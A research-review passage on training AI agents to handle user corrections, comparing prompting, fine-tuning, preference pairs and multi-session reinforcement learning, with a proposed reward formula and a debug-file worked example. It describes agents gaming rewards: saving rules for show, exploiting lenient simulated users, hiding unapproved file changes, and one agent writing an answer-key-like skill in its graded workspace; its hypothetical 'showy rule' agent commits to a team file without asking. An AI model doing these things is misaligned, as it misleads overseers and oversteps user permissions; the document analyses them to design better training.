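Developers can improve how an agent handles corrections in four ways, from least to most demanding: rewrite the instructions for its memory tool, give it worked examples, train it on pairs of better and worse responses, or use reinforcement learning over several sessions. Nobody seems to have trained an agent to choose among acknowledging a correction, asking about it, saving it and enforcing it. Most existing work trains models to remember facts to answer questions later.

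### Clearer instructions

Instructions require no training because the harness puts them in the context window. No reward signal improves their wording, so the developer has to test it on examples. Zhou and colleagues developed TellOnce's prompt for admitting corrections on 64 examples before testing it on the 192 instructions.

A prompt for updating memories is easy to word badly. The prompt in *Memory-R1* (2025) lets a model add, update, delete or keep a memory, and tells it to delete any memory that new information contradicts. That works for a fact such as an old address, but it could erase a lasting preference for short answers when the user says "be detailed this time". A better instruction, proposed here, would be: "Before changing a stored rule, decide whether the user wants to replace it or only make an exception."

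In *AdaMem*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested how much better instructions help. Their system keeps a written policy on what to remember about each person in a simulated user's life, such as a manager's final decisions, and revises it every week. When the user stated the preference directly, the policy's agreement with it rose from 53.3% in the first week to 95.0% in the tenth. When the system had to infer the preference from corrected answers, agreement reached only 63.3%.

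But the model didn't follow these policies well. With direct feedback, its policy was nearly correct, yet it saved 79.9% of the distractors the researchers had planted for it to ignore, along with 93.6% of the facts the user wanted. Mem0, which had no policy, saved 89.1% of the distractors and 88.9% of the wanted facts.

A trained agent would have to beat a strong untrained one. TellOnce, which uses only prompts and checks, cut violations on new ClawArena tasks from 99.8% to 34.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

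### Worked examples

A worked example contains a correction, its context and the right response, including the exact rule and where to save it. A developer can put a few examples in the prompt or use thousands for *fine-tuning*, which trains the model to reproduce the responses. As in the proposed test, the examples should include near-identical corrections that call for different responses.

Fine-tuning rewards the model for matching an example, whether or not the saved rule helps anyone later. It also tends to use tidy memories written by an expert, whereas in use the model has to work with memories that contain its own earlier mistakes. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) avoids this second problem by having the model write its own notes while a stronger model scores each token. Fei, Kang and colleagues argue that this method teaches a model to operate a memory system, but can't rank several valid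 notes by how useful they will be.

### Pairs of responses

Preference training uses two responses to the same correction, with a label for the better one, and makes the preferred kind of response more likely. For the debug-file message, one response might save "delete debug files" and the other "delete the debug files you created, except those the user asked for". Pairs suit this decision because the responses may differ by only one clause, and because which one is better can depend on the context.

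The labels are the weakness, because someone who sees only the two replies will probably choose the one that sounds better. Liang and colleagues point to earlier research in which training on human feedback made models less truthful. They also point to a proposed remedy, hindsight simulation, in which evaluators judge a response after seeing its simulated consequences. For corrections, the labeller would need to see the later sessions as well as the reply.

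The labeller also isn't the user, and *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) argues that the right reward for the same action can differ between users, and that users' behaviour is a noisy guide to what they want. Preference training on this decision seems untested.

### Reinforcement learning over several sessions

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program or judge scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The closest existing work is *MultiSessionCollab*, in which Mehri and colleagues trained two small models to write notes after each session. Each simulated user had three preferences about how the agent should help, and restated one whenever the agent violated it. A judge rewarded notes that covered all the restated preferences without inventing any. Formatting also counted, but less.

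The researchers first fine-tuned the models on examples, then used reinforcement learning. They tested the models with 100 new users, who each worked through 20 sessions on each of five problem sets in areas such as maths, logic and medicine.

| Model and measure | No memory | Memory | Memory and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, problems solved | 36.2% | 35.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, complaints per session | 2.67 | 2.62 | 2.01 |
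| Llama-3.1-8B, problems solved | 34.0% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, complaints per session | 2.63 | 2.11 | 1.85 |

Training clearly reduced repeated complaints, a main aim here. But every complaint expressed a lasting preference, so a model could get the top score by saving them all. Training gave it no incentive to leave one-off requests, such as "be detailed this time", unsaved. The judge also scored the notes as soon as the session ended, before anyone could know whether they would help.

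Fei and colleagues built a more elaborate reward. Their model takes notes on about ten turns of conversation at a time, making eight attempts that each start from the same memory. A second model then answers questions using only those notes, and each stretch of writing earns credit for the facts it contributed. Trap questions lower the score if the notes contain greetings or generic encouragement, and notes that grow quickly are penalized.

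The trained model averaged 55.5% on samples from six benchmarks across four memory systems, compared with 47.7% before training and 54.6% for Claude Opus 5. That is impressive for a model that uses only about three billion parameters at a time, although its lead over Opus was negligible in two of the systems. Fei and colleagues haven't yet tested which parts of the reward matter.

In the coding data, 14,348 questions tested whether the model had remembered something and only 178 were traps, which tested whether it had left something out, so the model got about 80 times as much practice at remembering. The traps covered small talk rather than one-off requests.

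*DeltaMem* (2026) scores the memory after each conversation by comparing it with a generated target. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Pan and Chen, 2026) scores each update separately for each user, because the same change can help one person and hurt another. It reports gains on four benchmarks.

| Research | What earns the reward | What it leaves out for this decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-R1* | Correct final answers | Whether the lesson changes the agent's conduct |
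| *DeltaMem* | A memory close to the target | Whether the notes improve later work |
| Fei and colleagues | Facts a reader can recover, with little clutter | One-off requests and the scope of rules |
| *MultiSessionCollab* | Notes that cover every complaint | Corrections the agent should not save |
| Pan and Chen | Useful updates, judged for each user | Permission to change shared files |

None of them trains an agent to ask before saving a rule or to decide when a rule needs a hook.

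### A proposed reward

An untested alternative is to score an agent's response to a correction by what happens in later tasks:

reward = (*V*₀ − *V*) − *aO* − *qQ* − *cT* − *uU*

- *V* is the number of later tasks that violate what the user wanted, and *V*₀ is the number for a copy of the agent that never received the correction.
- *O* is the number of tasks where the agent over-applies the correction.
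- *Q* is the number of questions it asks about saving.
- *T* is the context its stored rules use in later tasks, in thousands of tokens.
- *U* is the number of unapproved changes to shared files, hooks or settings.

The other letters are weights that set how much each fault reduces the reward. Saving a rule increases the reward only if the rule prevents a violation. Asking a question reduces the reward slightly, but a better rule can make up for that.

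A fixed copy of the model should carry out the later tasks while another copy learns to handle corrections. If the same model did both, it could raise its score by leaving more mess whenever it had no rule, which would increase *V*₀. Fei and colleagues also keep their answering model fixed, because otherwise better answers might come from better reading rather than better notes. Good notes don't close the access–compliance gap, so a separate round of training could then give the agent correct rules and reward it for following them.

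### One correction and three later tasks

Suppose the user writes, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping," and wants this to apply only to the current project. Three later tasks follow:

1. The user reports another bug in the same project.
2. The user asks for an error log in that project and wants to keep it.
3. The user reports a bug in a different project, whose team keeps all debugging output.

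The agent could respond in four ways, and in each case it deletes the current files first.

- *Apology:* it says how sorry it is, promises always to clean up and saves nothing.
- *Showy rule:* it announces a permanent "workspace hygiene policy" of 400 tokens, which requires deleting all debug files and logs. It saves the policy in the user's personal instruction file and commits a copy to the team's CLAUDE.md without asking.
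- *Private note:* it saves 40 tokens for this project, with an exception for files the user requested, and mentions this in one line.
- *Question:* it asks where the rule should apply, then saves the same note.

Suppose the penalty is 2 for each over-application or unapproved change, and 0.1 for each question or thousand tokens of context. For simplicity, assume the later agent follows every rule it receives.

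| Response | Violations prevented | Tasks with over-application | Cost of questions, context and unapproved changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Showy rule | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | −5.2 |
| Private note | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Question | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

A judge who read only the replies might well prefer the apology because it sounds considerate, or the showy rule because it looks thorough, and would find little to admire in the private note. Training on those judgements would therefore favour an agent that leaves the files again next time, or one that deletes another team's logs.

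The question scores slightly worse than the note here because the agent would have guessed the scope correctly. If the user instead wanted the rule in every project, and the third task is an ordinary bug in another project, the note scores 0.99, because it prevents only one of two violations, while the question scores 1.89. Asking is therefore better on average when the chance that the user wants the wider rule is above about 10%. An agent could learn this from many such cases, but only if the mixture of users in training resembles the real one.

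### What happens when agents write their own rules

Training of this kind relies on agents writing rules that help them later. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the rules they write often don't help. It tested agents on 87 tasks, from software to finance, and compared those with no skills, those with skills curated by experts, and those with skills the same model had written before attempting the task.

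| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The researchers then read some of the runs to find out why. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they audited, the agents never mentioned the skills they had written. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the effort needed for the task. When agents did use their own skills, they could repeat mistakes that the skills presented with confidence. In one case, a script replaced several expert checks with limits too loose to catch its own implausible answer.

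The clearest success was also misleading. An agent had written a skill in the same workspace where it would later be graded, and the skill listed the faulty components and the details the test would look for, which made it more like an answer key than a reusable lesson.

*SoK* (2026) reports that self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. The difference doesn't mean that agents have become worse at writing skills, because the models were different and, according to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the tasks and some of their instructions also changed between versions.

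These results are weaker evidence against rules based on corrections, which give the agent information it lacked. The agents here wrote their skills before anyone had told them what they were getting wrong. In *MultiSessionCollab*, Llama-3.3-70B, with no special training, solved 46.4% of problems when it used its own notes on users' complaints, compared with 41.8% without memory.

An agent's training should reward a self-written rule only if the later agent received it, and should test the rule on tasks the writer hasn't seen. Penalizing length may also help. Among the curated skills, the compact and standard-length ones raised success by about 20 points, while the longest raised it by only 0.7 points, although just five tasks had skills that long.

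### Credit that arrives too late

According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), delayed credit is the main obstacle to training memory. An agent saves a rule without knowing what the next tasks will be, and everything it saves changes later sessions. If a task fails 20 sessions later, the cause could be a missing rule, a badly worded one, a failed search or a lapse by the agent.

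A single score at the end also gives the model very little to learn from when success is rare. *MultiSessionCollab* and Fei and colleagues both use GRPO, which compares each attempt with others in its group. If all eight attempts in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from them. If only 5% of attempts lead to a rule that works in the later task, all eight will fail about 66% of the time.

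*Learning What to Remember* (2026) offers a partial solution by crediting each rewrite of the memory with the difference it makes over all the remaining tasks. The proposed reward similarly compares the agent with a copy that never received the correction. This takes a lot of compute, since testing eight responses to one correction on three later tasks each, plus three tasks for the comparison copy, requires 27 agent runs. Even then, a rule about annual tax reports might not affect any of them.

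### Learning the simulated user's mistakes

Simulated users' mistakes do more harm in training, where the agent learns them, than in testing, where they make the score less accurate. Zhou and colleagues' simulated users often missed the preference behind a real correction, and those in *MultiSessionCollab* were so unreliable on coding tasks that the researchers dropped coding from the benchmark.

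An agent will also learn to exploit whatever the simulated user tolerates. If that user answers every question cheerfully, only the penalty for questions keeps the agent from asking constantly. The agent can also fill an instruction file with impressive but useless rules if the user never opens it. Human-written corrections would help, and so would regularly testing the agent with real people who weren't part of its training.

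Agents can also learn to save corrections for show without intending to deceive anyone. Any reward for the visible act of saving encourages this, including praise from a judge who reads "I've added a permanent rule". An agent could also escape the penalty for unapproved changes by making changes that nobody detects. The training software should therefore compare all relevant files and settings before and after each session, including any the agent changed through shell commands.

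### Users who want different amounts of initiative

Some users want an agent to learn quietly, while others want to approve every rule. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) suggests letting users review proposed memories before the agent saves them. It also recommends training the part of the system that decides what to store. Training on an average user would satisfy neither group, and could make one person's taste the default for everyone. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) describes the same problem with a rejected travel itinerary, where the lesson might apply to that session, that user, a group of similar users or everybody.

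One option is to tell the agent how much initiative the user wants and adjust the penalty for asking questions to match. In the debug-file example, increasing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 for a user who hates interruptions raises the threshold for asking from about 10% to about 50%. The agent could then learn to respond to the same message by saving a private note for that user and asking a user who minds questions less. The penalty for unapproved changes to shared files should stay the same for both users.
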